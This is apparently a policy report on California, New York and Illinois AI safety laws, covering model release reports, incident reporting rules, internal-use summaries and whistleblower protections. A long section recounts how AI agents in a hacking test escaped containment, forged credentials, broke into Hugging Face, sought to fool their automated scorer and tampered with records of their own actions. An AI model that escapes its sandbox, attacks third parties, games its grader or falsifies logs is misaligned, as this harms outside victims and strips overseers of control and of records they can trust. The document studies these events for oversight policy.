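A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Some test results were high. On the RNA design test, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of human participants on average, and one of its eight attempts at predicting how sequences would perform beat the best participant. In the team exercise, biologists working with the model planned a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists.

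Anthropic still decided that the model fell short, mainly because red teamers found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic may well be right, but it calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this decision and doesn't state what combination of scores and ratings would have led to the opposite conclusion. The expert ratings also varied widely. Two chemists judged the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of 4. The red teamers generally used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released model does, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence.

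The card contains plenty of material for the third summary, on outside involvement. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself. SecureBio helped build tests, Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's RNA designs, and METR did its own testing on the risk of automated AI research. The law's reference to the "extent" of third-party involvement covers all of these roles, but a company gets much less outside scrutiny when it borrows an outsider's test and grades the answers itself than when it lets the outsider test the model.

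Google reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the capability levels in its April 2026 framework, but its explanations on biological and chemical weapons are hard to reconcile. In one entry, Google writes that the model lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth "necessary to complete priority harm journeys", meaning all the steps towards an attack. In the next, it reports that some experts obtained accurate and actionable information from the model on every step in both scenarios tested, enough to reach an alert threshold. These statements could both be true if the experts supplied the knowledge that the model lacked, and Google mentions that they had to steer it. But without the number of experts, their scores or the value of the alert threshold, a reader can't tell how close the model came to the critical level.

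In the same card, Google readily publishes numbers that help sell the model. The card gives results for eighteen ordinary capability benchmarks, mostly to a tenth of a percentage point and alongside competitors' scores. Two of these benchmarks measure biology research skills.

A verdict for each risk probably counts as a "summary" of results under SB 53. The card is weaker on the third summary, because Google neither names an outside evaluator nor states that it used none. The card also leaves out some of the seven basic facts. It doesn't list the languages the model supports, and for acceptable uses it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. SB 53 requires a report "containing" all seven, so it is unclear whether a reference to an older document is enough.

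A company can change its report after release, as OpenAI did for its strongest model of the same period. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and six days later revised its account of how it had tested the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend). It clarified which tests it had built after training and expanded its warning that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model reliable. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days after publication it added the Center for AI Safety's contribution to one of the biology tests. Both companies recorded their changes in a public log. SB 53 has no explicit rule on correcting a release report, so a company that edited its card without a log might not break any rule, provided that neither version was misleading.

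GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and OpenAI released it with functions such as writing exploits blocked. A large developer must summarise a finding like this in its release report if it concerns catastrophic risk and comes from an assessment under the developer's legal framework. Whether the company may release the model depends on what it promised in that framework, not on the report.

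### How complete are the reports?

A few cards can't show how the industry as a whole reports its tests, and the best systematic evidence predates the laws. McCaslin and colleagues developed the STREAM standard with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation methods, model performance, human or other baselines, and interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the total is 23 if each set of alternatives counts once.

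Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but only eight in full. Individual tests met far fewer, even counting partial credit: at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. In OpenAI's, one test met 11 of 20 and another 8 of 22.

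None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked an example question, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes thresholds, human baselines and numbers of attempts for several tests, which is consistent with the researchers' impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. But its section on chemical and biological risks still contains no example question and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about the higher threshold. Nobody appears to have repeated the researchers' scoring on reports published since SB 53 took effect. Their sample was small, and they chose it from companies that already disclosed more than most.

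*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies and a much broader subject. This third edition of the index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which include training data and other matters that the state laws do not cover. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

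Some of the drop may come from changes to the index rather than from companies becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators more demanding and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Still, an average of 40 out of 100 in the month before SB 53 took effect suggests that companies were leaving a lot out of their voluntary disclosures.

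The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, like DeepSeek and Mistral, received a failing grade, even though SB 53 had applied to xAI for about half a year. These grades cover safety practices in general and don't directly measure release reports, but they show that companies under the same disclosure law can still differ greatly in how they handle safety.

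The Illinois Act requires large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". California and New York have no such requirement. If companies used common fields for each test's name, score, number of attempts and human baseline, researchers could use software to compare hundreds of reports and spot missing entries. But the Act neither defines "machine-readable" nor lists any fields, so a company could perhaps comply by publishing its usual paragraphs in a file that software can read.

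Better formatting also can't show whether a test was good or its reported result was true. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for combining published test results from many sources, scores how completely developers document their evaluations. It warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of rigorous testing, when the score measures only documentation.

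## Which safety incidents must be reported, and which fall outside the law?

Besides publishing a report when they release a model, developers must report certain safety incidents, whether or not the model involved has been released. The list of reportable incidents is short. California officials concluded that it did not include a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, which the company called unprecedented.

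### Four kinds of incident

The state laws each list four kinds of critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the full text of the Act, defines them in this way:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
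- Loss of control: a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California requires companies to report incidents involving model weights or loss of control only if someone is injured, though a single minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. It might not have to file one even then, because it can't easily see what the thief does with the weights or connect a later injury to the theft.

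An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, was broader and required companies to report theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). A small change on 5 September, about a week before the final votes, made injury or death a condition for reporting. Staff of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper they were unable to say who had made the edits or why.

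Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that theft is dangerous even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the removal of weights a "huge, huge red flag" for the same reason. A report of theft is most useful to authorities while the thief is still preparing to use the model, but SB 53 doesn't require one at that stage.

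The Legislature kept a somewhat wider definition in the part of SB 53 that protects employees, where a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law covers, not what a company must report.

The catastrophe category is hard to interpret. The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or damage passes $1 billion. The state would learn of such a disaster without a report, although it might need the report to learn that an AI model was involved. A lawyer could argue that smaller harms from the same kind of conduct also count, since the Act says its terms should be interpreted liberally.

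Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, so it is the only one under which a report can warn the state in advance. The exception for evaluations makes sense because developers try to elicit deception in tests, and reporting every instance would be of little use. The condition about catastrophic risk is more troublesome because the statute doesn't explain how an episode of deception "demonstrates" a materially increased risk, and the company makes that judgment first.

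### Deadlines and what starts the clock

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. The Act doesn't define discovery, so a company could argue that it only suspected an incident until its investigation ended.

New York allows less delay. Its RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, according to a guide from IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours.

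California and New York set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning this. Read literally, the rule applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights or a loss of control qualifies only after someone has died or been injured. A developer that expected the first injury tomorrow might therefore have no duty under this rule to warn anybody today, though other laws might require it.

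### What a report contains and who sees it

A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to name the cause or describe its repairs. If it learns more later, it can choose whether to file an amended report.

Members of the public may also file reports. In both states, the responsible office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider also has to explain why the event qualifies, which is difficult without access to the company's records. The victim of an AI-driven attack may not know which company's model was involved.

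The reports are exempt from public records requests. The California Legislature justified this by saying that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired software flaw, but a weaker one for withholding, a year later, the fact that a named company filed a report. California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports remain exempt from records requests.

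The public will learn about incidents through anonymised, aggregated reports, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027 and New York's office from 1 January 2028. New York's report will also include any changes to the law that the office recommends. The reports may contain little detail. San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that SB 53 covered when Newsom signed it, so the office can't say much about an incident without hinting at who was responsible. A total of zero could mean that no incidents happened, that none met the definitions or that nobody reported any.

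Both states may also accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. In New York, a company using this option would have to send the state a copy of each federal report. California's law has no such requirement, so the state might stop receiving reports itself if Congress or a federal agency created a reporting system and California recognised it.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

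In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could obtain software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

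- 26 May: agents in training exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using forbidden internet access and an improvised message board.
- 26 and 27 June: agents taking the hacking test obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: after the service crashed, staff found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
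- 8 to 13 July: agents found other ways onto the internet. They collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were lying exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible.
- 19 and 20 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were looking at the same incident.
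- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

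OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions, but the researchers concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

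### Does the break-in meet any of the definitions?

SB 53's weights and loss-of-control categories apply only if someone is hurt, and neither company reported any injuries. That rules out the weights category, regardless of what the agents copied. It also rules out loss of control, even though the agents escaped their test environment and spent several days attacking another company without OpenAI noticing, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The incident would have become reportable if, for example, the attack had disabled a hospital system and a patient had been injured.

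The incident comes closer to the catastrophe category in the type of conduct, but not in the amount of damage. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the Act lists both as conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. The Act also counts intangible property, so stolen code and data could add to the damage. But the losses the two companies described, though serious, were far below $1 billion.

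Whether the break-in must be reported as deception is much harder to decide. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exemption more broadly, saying the reporting rules cover only incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the break-in. OpenAI could argue that it prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks and that tricking a computer system is a normal part of hacking. But the agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, and they attacked the systems that confined them.

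Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had succeeded on a small scale, making it look in places as though they had run a different command. Where the agents' written reasoning mentioned this deception, it was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. A scorer that only grades the test may not be part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The forged administrator credentials that OpenAI described are a better fit, because the agents used a fake to get past an access system, which is plainly a control.

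The remaining condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the episode the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and said it showed that such groups could break into well-defended production systems. One argument for reporting it is that agents able to do this to Hugging Face could do far worse to a power company. The argument against is that these agents were after a test score, and OpenAI has since shut down the research model that did most of the damage. The statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each of these facts.

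The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the law's deception category gave the office at least an arguable basis for asking for a report.

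If the break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, counting from 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack. It told the public well before that deadline. The timing is harder to judge for the earlier events. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in May. The company acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. If the deadline is counted from discovery, a company gets more time to report when it doesn't understand what its staff have found.

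In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. SB 53 didn't require the companies to report those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

### Wiener's criticism and OpenAI's request

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because an incident could become reportable under it in several ways. Of those who had dismissed such risks as science fiction, he said, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress when he said this, so he had reasons to present the veto as a mistake. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

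New York's RAISE Act was broader before its March 2026 amendment. Under the original version, an incident was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author, told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The scenarios in the bill included a model acting without a user's request, a model escaping and humans losing control of a model. OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that its agents' behaviour in July fell outside all of these.

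On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

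Extending SB 53 to models in training, as requested, would change little unless the Legislature also changed the law's definitions. The incident rules already apply to unreleased models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. California got no report because nobody was injured and the state didn't think the deception category applied.

OpenAI's proposed definition would do that for attacks on outsiders. It doesn't require an injury, and because it covers conduct that "could" compromise a third party, it may include failed attempts. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, but most of the warning signs that came before it would not. When agents took over Artifactory in June, the systems they compromised and the confidential information at stake were OpenAI's own. The definition would exclude a theft of OpenAI's weights for the same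 reason. Outsiders are least likely to discover these internal events on their own, so a duty to report them would add the most.

### How broad should the definition be?

Near misses, such as the events of May and June 2026, show which safeguards are failing before anyone is hurt. If OpenAI had reported those events, the state could have asked why hacking tests resumed two days after staff found a compromised service, and other laboratories might have checked their own package servers. But the Office of Emergency Services would have needed to understand the reports and act on them quickly, which is a lot to expect from an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

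A careless definition of a reportable incident could easily overwhelm the reporting system. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. Models often look for shortcuts in tests, so a rule covering every attempt to get around a restriction would produce an enormous number of reports about trivial misbehaviour. Companies might also report everything to protect themselves, leaving officials to find the few serious cases. The Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and others lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make, and concludes that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

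The number of reports depends largely on what counts as one incident. If a company had to file one report for each containment failure, OpenAI would have had to file perhaps four or five from May to July: for the internet access in May, the takeover of Artifactory in June, the Hugging Face break-in, and the later attack on its own infrastructure. An office could read that many from each of five companies, but not a separate report for each of the 700 agents that joined the attack.

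The trigger should also be something staff can recognise at the time. The people who saw the June alert did not think it was important enough to stop a test, and they probably would not have judged that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They could have answered a factual question more reliably, such as whether an agent had reached the internet when it was supposed to be offline, or had gained administrator rights that nobody gave it. A rule based on such facts would still cover some harmless cases, but most of them would need only a two-line notice, with a full report only if the office asked.

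### How would anyone learn of an unreported incident?

The Office of Emergency Services would learn of a safety incident mostly by luck, or because the company chose to disclose it. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a developer's systems or logs. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

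Victims are one source of information about incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face could not have said whose model it was, so it would have struggled to explain to California why the event involved a frontier model. Evidence inside OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. A smaller victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed the intrusion.

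Journalists can also bring undisclosed incidents to light. In early September 2026, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website, as Mission Local recounted. The Reuters report came more than a month after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face. Employees can also come forward. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, but investigators usually need a reason to start looking, and in this case OpenAI had supplied it.

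Outside researchers can check a company's account if the company gives them access. Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand unredacted records, took no payment and corrected the public understanding of what the agents were trying to do. But they agreed to leave out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how well the company had investigated. Their findings therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should have recognised the danger sooner. A regulator would need to know that to decide when the reporting period had started.

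When an incident stays inside the company, there is no victim to make it public. Deception is the hardest kind of incident to discover, because the model is acting to evade the monitoring that the company relies on to detect it. If the company never discovers the deception, the 15-day reporting period never begins.

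## What must companies tell governments about models used only internally?

Large frontier developers must regularly file confidential reports on the risks of using their own models in-house, in addition to reporting incidents.

### Why internal use matters

A company must publish a release report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. Until then, it can use the model as heavily as its framework allows without publishing anything about that model. Staff can have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor, and they may give it access to internal systems that customers can't reach. A company can use its strongest model internally for months before the public learns what the model can do.

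Some models are never released to the public. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, so no release report would have described it. At the August 2026 hearing on the incident, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told legislators that none of the cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved an attacker, according to the CalMatters transcript. He said the companies were training or testing the systems internally, and the businesses that were harmed did not know it was happening.

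Internal use can also speed up AI research. A company whose models do much of its research could progress rapidly without outsiders noticing until its next product appears. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) warns that without strict checks, such developments could lead humans to lose "visibility into and control of AI technology development".

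### A summary of whatever the company assessed

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The word "any" means that this sentence doesn't itself require a company to assess anything. A company must make assessments only if its own framework commits it to them, though the framework must describe how the company handles the risks of internal use. A company that promises a full assessment whenever staff start using a new model will have plenty to summarise, while one that promises only a yearly review may have nothing new to send for the other three quarters.

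The law also doesn't define a "summary". It lists four things that the form for reporting an incident must include, but none for these filings. A company need not name the models its staff use, describe the systems those models can reach or give any test results. The web page where companies file, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and adds no guidance on content. It also repeats a legislative finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The law makes the internal-use filings mandatory but doesn't standardise them, so officials may be unable to compare two companies or to tell whether the risk at one company has grown since its last filing.

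"Internal use" has no definition either. An engineer who has a model write code is clearly using it, but a company that is training or testing a model, as OpenAI was doing in July, may or may not be. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that "use" doesn't cover everything a company does with a model. On that reading, a company could leave out its assessment of the risk that agents escape from a test, or that a thief copies an unreleased model's weights. The state could reply that the Legislature wanted frameworks to cover models that get around oversight during internal use, and that agents do this in tests too.

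The duty covers internal use of any frontier model, including one that customers already have.

A company can report honestly and still omit a serious danger, because it only has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Suppose that in June 2026 a company had considered whether its AI agents might break into another business and expected a few million dollars in damage. That is far below the $1 billion threshold, so unless the company also foresaw mass casualties, it would have had no catastrophic risk to summarise.

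The schedule is also loose. A California company can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" one by telling Cal OES in writing, and Cal OES has no power to approve or reject the choice. The New York State Senate text lets a company request a different schedule, but the office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to it. Even three months is a long time in this field, because serious events can begin and end between two quarterly filings. Less than seven weeks passed between the day OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in training and the day they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

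The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to the summaries, since it isn't limited to public documents. But the rules on redaction apply only to published documents, so a company doesn't have to tell Cal OES what it left out of a summary or why, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to keep the full assessment. If an investigator questioned a summary two years later, the company might already have deleted the evidence behind it.

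### Who may read the summaries

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publicly disclose their internal-use assessments. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The table compares California's rules with those that will apply in New York from January 2027.

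| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to filing every three months | The company sets a reasonable schedule and informs the office | The company requests a reasonable schedule and the office must agree |
| Duty to review filings | Incident reports only | Incident reports only |
| Staff who may read the summaries | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those authorised to know |
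| Sharing with other government bodies | No express power to share summaries | At the office's discretion; it must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Office's yearly report | Incidents only | Incidents, and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |

In California, no official has an express duty to read the internal-use summaries. The public won't see even an anonymised digest of them, because the yearly report covers only incidents. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the clause that lets Cal OES pass on information covers incident reports and reports from covered employees, not internal-use summaries. An official who read something alarming in a summary would therefore need another legal basis for telling the Attorney General. The Attorney General could presumably ask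 the company for the summary during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

New York's version is better on this point. Its office can send a summary to any government body that could act on it. Its yearly report can also draw on what the office learns, as long as the report doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

The Legislature gave the same reasons for this secrecy as for incident reports. Public safety is a sound reason to withhold some of the content, since an assessment might explain how a model could get past a company's monitoring, which could help a hacker. But protecting the response to an incident is hardly relevant to a routine assessment. The exemption also covers the whole filing, even harmless parts such as a statement that staff have begun using a new model. In its own findings, however, the Legislature recognised that companies research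 their technologies' impacts internally, and that public trust would benefit from more access to information about what frontier models can do.

Both states can accept a federal system in place of their own incident-reporting rules. Neither law appears to extend this option to the internal-use summaries, so companies may still have to file those summaries even if a state does so.

### Can Cal OES make use of what it receives?

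Legislators added this work for Cal OES to SB 53 so late that the bill's cost analysis did not include the office's share, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Governor's budget then proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the office to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. It also proposed eight positions and about $2.2 million for the Department of Justice's work on SB 53. In March 2026 the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open for a later decision.

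If SB 53 still covers only the five companies that San Francisco Public Press counted in 2025, the office should receive about twenty summaries a year, which two people could easily read. Judging the summaries is much harder, because an official can't challenge a company's conclusion that its model is safe to use in-house without understanding how the company tested and monitored the model. The official would also want to see supporting evidence, which the office has no power to demand.

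The office's expertise is mainly in cybersecurity. The filing portal belongs to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the state created in 2018 to reduce the harm from cyberattacks. Its staff are well placed to assess a summary about hacking, but probably less able to assess one about biological weapons or automated AI research. The office has recruited at least one person who knows the field, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 with Ziosi and others while at the University of Oxford. Hiring more may be difficult. At the August hearing, a witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks called the shortage of people qualified to manage very complex systems one of the biggest problems for state and local organisations.

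Snow told legislators that the assessments would help the centre identify patterns of risk that "threat actors may seek to exploit". This is a natural aim for a cybersecurity centre, but it treats the summaries as information about outside attackers, and Snow later stressed that the summer's incidents involved no outside attackers. An official who reads a summary for weaknesses a hacker might use could miss signs that the company is losing control of its own model.

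It isn't publicly known whether any summaries have arrived. Snow said the office "can receive quarterly summaries". When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the portal, he spoke only about the summer's incidents. SB 53 had then been in force for more than seven months, long enough for a company on the three-month schedule to have filed twice. The Act protects the contents of the filings but doesn't obviously prevent the office from saying how many it has received.

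Snow also said that the centre had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and was still writing its procedures for handling reports of extreme AI risk. These steps are sensible, but they came after the first serious incidents.

### What companies choose to publish

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts of the summer's incidents were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of those incidents through voluntary disclosure.

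Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest voluntary counterpart to the state filings. They come out about as often, but anyone can read them, and they weigh the risks against the benefits, which SB 53 doesn't require. However, Anthropic withheld many of its internal measures of how AI affects its research from the public version of the August 2026 report.

A confidential submission to Cal OES would be a natural place for those withheld figures, since competitors wouldn't see them, but SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to include them. Anthropic could therefore give the state less information in confidence than it gives the public.

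OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in contained the kind of detail a regulator would want about internal use, but OpenAI published it only after the victim disclosed the incident. The account describes how one set of safeguards failed, and it can't replace regular reports on how staff use unreleased models when nothing appears to have gone wrong.

A company can also stop or narrow voluntary publication, just as Anthropic has weakened some of its other voluntary commitments. The state filing appears less informative, but a company can't lawfully stop filing when it has bad news to report.

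### Proposals for closer oversight

Two publications from November 2026 treat internal development as an unresolved policy problem. Ziosi and co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they list recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. The internal-use filings are the law's most direct evidence on that problem, but they can't inform policy much if only a few officials may see them and none has to analyse them.

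Eight days later, Governor Newsom released recommendations that go much further. California's Government Operations Agency drew them up after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. Newsom proposes that companies undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. He also proposes requiring transparency about automated AI research and giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

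Independent testing during development would change the most. The state would no longer depend on the assessments a company chose to make, and testers could examine powerful models while they were still in-house. Newsom accused the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies, and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", when he announced the recommendations. This criticism also applies, in milder form, to California's own internal-use rule, which lets the company decide what to assess, how much of each assessment to summarise and, within reason, when to file.

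A smaller reform would specify what a summary must contain. It could require a company to list the unreleased models its staff use, the systems those models can reach, whether the models can act without a person's approval, and how often they have evaded a restriction since the last filing. Officials with no background in AI research could compare these facts from one quarter to the next and ask about sudden changes. California would probably need to amend SB 53 to require this, since Cal OES has no general power to make rules under it. New York's office has that power, so it could try to set these requirements itself when filings begin in 2027.

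## What protection do employees have if they report a violation?

Much of what these laws require is self-reporting that nobody outside the company can verify from the evidence available to them. An official usually can't tell whether a company's summary of its internal risks is accurate, but the people who ran the tests can. If a company leaves a bad result out of a release report, or wrongly decides that an agent's deception wasn't serious enough to report, its own staff may be the only people who can contradict it. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June 2026 that a hacking test had set off an alarm, weeks before Hugging Face or the state knew of any problem.

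Staff who speak up risk their jobs, so SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code.

### Who may report, and about what

The chapter protects a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists no job titles. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. Information security staff may too, because the chapter counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if the only harm is property loss. A narrower reading would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risk, and a court may have to choose between these readings.

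The chapter doesn't mention contractors, whom companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. But according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), California defines "employee" broadly, so a contractor who works full-time for one developer may be able to argue that they are covered.

A protected report can concern a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading safety claim, a missing incident report or a breach of the company's own framework. It can also concern a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a violation or danger, but doesn't have to be right.

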